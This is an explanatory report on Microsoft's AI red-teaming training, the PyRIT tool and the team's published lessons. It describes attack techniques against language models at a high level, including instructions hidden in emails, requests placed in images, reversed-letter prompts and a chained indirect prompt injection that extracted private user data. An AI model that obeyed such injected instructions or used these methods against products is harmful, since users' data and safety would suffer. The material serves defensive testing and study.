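Asking the judge whether the reply achieved the objective, instead of whether it was a refusal, produces fewer false alarms but misses more successful attacks. In one such configuration, 89% of flags were correct, but the scorer caught only 70% of successful attacks. The better choice depends on whether the tester has time to read the extra flags from the refusal question.

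Scorers that rate severity sometimes give a high rating to a refusal because it repeats the dangerous words in the request. Microsoft's *Refusal Scorer* recommends using one model call to detect refusals and a second to rate severity. If a content filter blocked the reply, PyRIT counts it as a refusal without calling a model.

Ratings are also more reliable for some subjects than for others. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 0.16 for violence but 0.34 for software exploits. The larger difference is more than one step on the judge's five-point scale.

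In a multi-turn attack, a wrong score also affects whether the attack continues. As Song notes, the attack ends as soon as a response is scored as a success. A false positive on the second turn therefore stops the test before it can show whether a third or fourth turn would have worked. If the scorer misses a real success, the attack continues, and if the scorer never detects that success, the results wrongly show that the model resisted.

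In the Talk Python interview, Westerhoff and Lutz also describe a PyRIT mode that lets a person edit the attacking model's prompt before it is sent and decide the final score. For someone doing the labs alone, PyRIT's scorer could partly replace the missing reviewers, since it returns a verdict and a reason. But a beginner would need some of the reviewers' judgement to know when to reject its verdict.

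### How far the code has dated

The code in episodes 9 and 10 went out of date quickly. Microsoft published a trial version of release 0.10.0 on September 4, 2025, less than two months after the videos came out, according to TrustThink's *PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI)* (2025). According to Microsoft's *Releases*, 0.10.0 breaks existing code by replacing orchestrators with "executors", the new framework for running attacks. PyRIT's documentation now calls the part that runs a test an "attack".

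| Name in the videos | Later name |
|---|---|
| Prompt-sending orchestrator | `PromptSendingAttack` |
| Red teaming orchestrator | `RedTeamingAttack` |
| Crescendo orchestrator | Crescendo attack |
| DALL-E target | `OpenAIImageTarget` |

The same round of changes separated objectives from prompts. For example, the objective might be to get an offensive joke, while the prompt might be a sad story about a grandmother who used to tell such jokes. Older versions stored both as prompts. A scorer can now judge the reply by what the attacker wanted, even when the prompt conceals it.

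Microsoft at first kept some of the old classes and marked them as deprecated. Version 1.0.0, released on July 24, 2026, removed the remaining support for older code, according to *PyRIT*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake. The release also renamed more parts and changed how memory stores conversations, so users need to migrate old results. The version on the Python Package Index in early December 2026 was 1.2.1, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT*.

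Chikanov's code therefore won't run unchanged on the current version. The lab notebooks date from a May 2025 event and may have the same problem. A learner who wants to type along could install version 0.9.0, the last full release before the videos, though it may not work with newer models. The current version is better for testing a real product.

The explanation in episode 8 is much less dated. Microsoft's documentation from January 2025 and the current version describe nearly the same design, and in several sentences only the word "orchestrator" has changed. PyRIT has since gained a command-line scanner for repeatable tests and CoPyRIT, a graphical interface for people who prefer not to write code. Microsoft also offers the AI Red Teaming Agent, a hosted service built on PyRIT.

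Agents are harder to test with the method in the videos, which is to judge what a model writes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* finds PyRIT useful for testing how the model inside an agent responds to manipulation, but PyRIT doesn't run agents or their tools by itself. To find out whether a hijacked assistant would actually send the email, a tester has to connect PyRIT to the working application and check the outbox.

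## How much of the team's method reaches its students

The AI Red Team described its method in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), published in January 2025, six months before the free videos came out. The paper drew on more than 80 operations, which had covered more than 100 products by October 2024. Its 26 authors include Minnich and Lopez, who taught the 2024 Black Hat course, and Chikanov, who presented the videos with them. So the teachers knew the method, including any parts the courses leave out.

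The two totals measure how much work the team did, but not how well it went. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many failures they found, how many the developers fixed, or how long an operation usually took. They describe five operations as case studies without naming the products.

### How the team describes a test

The team breaks every test down into the same parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues apply them to an imagined attack on an email assistant and to a real test of an image generator, among other cases:

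| Part | Email assistant | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises email | A model that turns text into pictures |
| Actor | A scammer | An average user |
| Technique | Hiding instructions in an email | Describing people without giving their gender |
| Weakness | The model confuses instructions with other text | The model is biased |
| Impact | The user may click a malicious link and lose data | The pictures may reinforce stereotypes |

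The team records the technique and the exact steps so that someone else can reproduce the failure. Where possible, it also matches the technique to an entry in MITRE's public catalogues of attacks.

The image test looked for gender bias and involved no attacker. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, and ran each one 50 times, since a single picture can't reveal a tendency. They labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the pictures but no counts, so readers can't tell how strong the bias was.

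None of the ten free episodes presents this scheme. A learner who gets the password file in lab 1 has practised a technique, but doesn't have to work out which weakness made it work or what harm it would cause in a real product. Developers need to know both to decide how urgent a fix is.

### The eight lessons and the courses

Bullwinkel and colleagues sum up the team's experience in eight lessons. The free series and the paid courses cover them unevenly:

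| Lesson | Free series and labs | Paid courses, as advertised |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand what the system can do and where people use it | No episode; the labs supply the target and the goal | Not mentioned |
| 2. Simple attacks can break AI systems | Episodes 3–6, all twelve labs | Prompt injection and other AI-specific flaws |
| 3. Red teaming is not benchmarking | No episode | Not mentioned |
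| 4. Automation helps a team test more | Episodes 8–10 | Automated methods |
| 5. Human judgement is crucial | Brief remarks | Not mentioned, though reviewers scored lab work at Black Hat |
| 6. Responsible AI harms are common and hard to measure | Episode 1, some lab topics | A main topic |
| 7. Language models amplify old security risks and add new ones | New risks only | Both at Black Hat |
| 8. The work is never complete | A remark in episode 2 | Real Microsoft cases of finding and fixing flaws |

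In the first episode of Microsoft's video series, Minnich explains that the content comes from the introductory part of the team's training and that the full Black Hat course goes further. The descriptions of the paid courses are short, so the classes may have covered topics that aren't listed.

The team can promise viewers of the videos that they don't need a PhD, because simple attacks work. Academic researchers often use a model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to an input will produce the output they want. This takes a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that hand-written attacks often work as well. In one case study, a model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the testers put the same request in a picture.

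The team also found that the most effective attacks often combine several weaknesses in a product. In one operation, the testers first used prompts in less common languages to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The labs don't let students practice building such a chain, because each one sets a single goal in a chat application.

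### Choosing what to test

In an operation, the testers start from the harm a product could do and work backwards to the ways an attacker or user might cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from a favourite attack.

The testers consider what the model can do. A small model that can't read base64 won't follow instructions written in it, so testing it for such attacks is probably a waste of time. Greater ability can also create a weakness. In the Phi-3 family, the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions, which may have made them easier to jailbreak.

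The testers also consider what people will use the product for. The same model could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' medical records, and a mistake in a medical summary could do far more damage than one in a story.

Learners don't make these choices in the labs, because each lab displays its goal at the top of the screen. Microsoft covers the subject in a separate training module on planning and carrying out red-teaming exercises, according to the module's *Summary*. The AI Red Team's page on Microsoft Learn also links to guidance on threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how), a classification of machine-learning failures and the eight lessons. Someone who only watches the videos and does the labs could become good at attacking chatbots without having to decide which chatbot or which harm deserves the effort.

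### Ordinary software flaws and agents

One of the case studies involves no prompt. The team tested an AI service that processed videos and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file that caused the service to send requests to internal systems the attacker couldn't reach directly. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

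Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an attack by outside researchers on encrypted conversations with GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The services sent replies in pieces whose sizes revealed each token's length, and the researchers could reconstruct much of the text from those lengths. The companies had to change how they sent the data, because no change to the model would have prevented the attack.

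The free series doesn't teach viewers to look for such flaws. Black Hat advertised the paid course as covering them, though the Oslo and on-demand outlines don't mention them.

The videos mention agents only in passing, for example when Minnich notes that an injected instruction can trigger tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat agents as a major reason why the team's work has grown. They give developers a strict rule, which is to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in that input. Episode 7 gives a more optimistic account of what marking untrusted text can achieve. Of the paid courses, the on-demand one covers agents most clearly.

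### Harms that need a human judge

Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for a model to produce harmful content for an ordinary user by accident than to produce the same content for someone who worked to get it. The team plays both kinds of user, but learners always play the attacker in the labs.

The team has tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, including someone who has lost a loved one and someone who says they intend to harm themselves. It was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, with examples of acceptable and risky replies and a ranking of possible harms by severity. A self-study lab on this would be hard to build, because software can check whether a reply contains a password, but a learner would need someone qualified to explain why a sympathetic reply was dangerous.

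Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a model can judge simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. They asked specialists to assess content that neither the team nor a model could evaluate. Most learners have no specialist to ask, even though one lab that Microsoft rates as easy involves a biological toxin.

The team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The safety training had been in English only, but refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume this holds for languages with less training data. They also point out that translating a test isn't enough, because what counts as harmful differs between cultures. PyRIT can translate a prompt, but a person still has to decide what would be harmful where people will use the product.

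### Reuse inside Microsoft

Other groups at Microsoft have built products and training on the team's work. The AI Red Teaming Agent combines PyRIT with the safety evaluations in Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. Narasimhan (2025), in *MSIgnite Lab 516*, explains how it works:

1. The service takes harmful requests from a prepared set.
2. PyRIT alters them, for example by reversing the letters.
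3. The service sends them to the application under test.
4. A model judges the replies.
5. A scorecard shows the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that worked.

This helps beginners, because PyRIT users otherwise have to supply their own starting prompts. Narasimhan and Minsoo Thigpen, a product manager, taught the service in a workshop at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2025. They allotted ten minutes to setup and fifty to exercises. Participants ran the first scan by opening a notebook and clicking "Run All". Thigpen also presented the service in an online session for Microsoft Reactor, the company's programme of developer events.

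A scan like this is closer to benchmarking than to red teaming, as the team's third lesson distinguishes them. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that benchmarks make it easy to compare models on the same data, but only for harms already defined. A prepared set of requests has the same limitation. Red teaming takes more work but can find new harms. The Ignite workshop also let participants write their own prompts, which is closer to the team's method if they think carefully about the application first.

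The service goes further on agents than the free videos do. In November 2025, Microsoft was offering a preview of tests that check whether an agent takes prohibited actions, leaks sensitive data, strays from its task or obeys instructions hidden in outside material.

A second workshop that month was for people who defend systems. *Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025) has participants trigger three kinds of alert in Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, with a jailbreak attempt, a phishing link and a suspicious automated program. They investigate each alert, tighten the security settings and repeat the attack to see whether the change worked. The public labs lack this fixing and retesting. But Defender already recognises these attacks, and Swift compares part of the workshop to the harmless file used to check whether antivirus software is running. The workshop gives participants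 good practice in responding to known attacks but little in finding new ones.

### Reuse outside Microsoft

Independent teachers have also used the material, though two examples aren't enough to tell how common this is. A course on Udemy, a marketplace for online classes, has students set up the Playground Labs on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and work through all twelve challenges. An instructor writing on SQLServerCentral, a site for database professionals, gave the compiled videos to students of an AI course at a statewide audit conference in South Carolina. Auditors aren't among the main audiences Microsoft names, so the videos have reached at least some people outside those audiences.

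The other evidence of reach comes from GitHub, where Microsoft publishes the code. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics* has an early count for the labs, and SourcePulse's page on the labs has a later one from when the repository was two months old. Counts for PyRIT come from Ecosyste.ms, a copy of Microsoft's *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)*, and the software directory AppSec Santa.

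| Date | Project | Stars | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2025 | Playground Labs | 790 | 102 forks | Ecosyste.ms |
| Probably mid-2025 | Playground Labs | 1,474 | – | SourcePulse |
| About September 2025 | PyRIT | 2,851 | 552 forks | Ecosyste.ms |
| February 2026 | PyRIT | about 3,400 | 661 forks, 117 contributors | AppSec Santa |
| July 2026 | PyRIT | about 4,200 | 1,669 commits | Microsoft |

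A star is a bookmark made by someone with an account, who may never install the software. A fork is a copy someone may make to change the code or just to keep it. Contributors and commits (saved sets of changes) measure work on the software rather than use of it. PyRIT's stars grew by nearly half between September 2025 and July 2026, so interest was still rising, but Microsoft employees can star and copy the code too.

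Ecosyste.ms found academic email addresses for only 4 of the 75 people who had contributed code to PyRIT by about September 2025. This suggests that few contributions came from universities, though academics may have used private addresses. The data doesn't show how many of the other 71 worked for Microsoft.

Narasimhan's slides include a much larger number, 190,781 runs in under 180 days. It is listed under Foundry's safety evaluations, separately from PyRIT, and the slide describes those evaluations as used within Microsoft and by outside customers. The number therefore shouldn't be treated as a measure of PyRIT's use, or of outside use alone.

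### Evidence of learning

None of these figures shows whether anyone learned to test an AI system. Microsoft's page for the free series lists what viewers will understand by the end, but has no test, certificate, enrolment figure or completion rate.

Learning would have been easier to measure in the Black Hat course, which had progress tracking and human reviewers, but Microsoft's guide to the labs gives no results from the course. Even completion rates would show which attacks beginners find hard. A stronger test would be to give former students an unfamiliar product, with no goal on the screen, and compare their findings with an experienced team's.

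### What critics say about red teaming

Better training wouldn't answer every objection to red teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research and examined six red-teaming exercises, including Microsoft's work on Bing Chat. They found no agreement on what red teaming is, what it should look for or what testers should report. They accept that it can be valuable inside a company, but argue that presenting it as the answer to every AI safety concern verges on "security theater", a show of protection.

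Their study also found that when time was short, some testers kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce and left other risks unexplored. Newly trained testers who have practised only a few well-known attacks could easily do the same.

Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for anyone planning a test. Before starting, testers should explain why they chose one vulnerability over others and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, they should report what the test cost and who is responsible for fixing the problems. Students don't work through these questions in the labs, because the early ones are settled in advance and the later ones never come up. A teacher could add the list to the existing labs without writing new code.

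In the team's paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues already concede much of this. They ask how the field should standardise its methods and reports, and offer their scheme for describing tests as a step towards that. They reject the idea that technical work alone can guarantee safety. Their more modest aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth, through repeated testing and fixing, with help from regulation. In its summary of the paper, Microsoft calls red teaming the "first step", to be followed by measuring and managing the risks. But the paper's case studies would leave many of Feffer and colleagues' questions unanswered, including what each test cost and how much risk was acceptable.

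Other criticism comes from within the company. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) is by Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft Research but used no internal information. They ask whose values decide what counts as harm. They argue that social media companies first relied on their own engineers to judge content, and so underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. AI companies could repeat the mistake. The AI Red Team defines its categories of harm with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, under the company's own standard. In its paper, the team calls for people from more cultures and professions to take part, but that doesn't give outsiders a say in the final decision.

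Gillespie and colleagues also worry about the testers, who may have to imagine being a harasser or a trafficker to do the job well, and then read what the model produces. They compare this to content moderation, which has left some workers with post-traumatic stress disorder, and add that testers may feel guilty about the role they played. Automation could reduce the exposure, but it could also make it easier for companies to overlook the remaining human work.

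The team takes testers' well-being seriously. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers need to be able to stop when necessary and to get mental health support, and they thank Jina Suh, a co-author of Gillespie's essay, for feedback. Siva Kumar, the team's founder, co-wrote *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) with Suh and two more of the essay's authors. None of the free episodes is about testers' well-being, although some of the labs involve weapons and someone doing them at home has no team to turn to.
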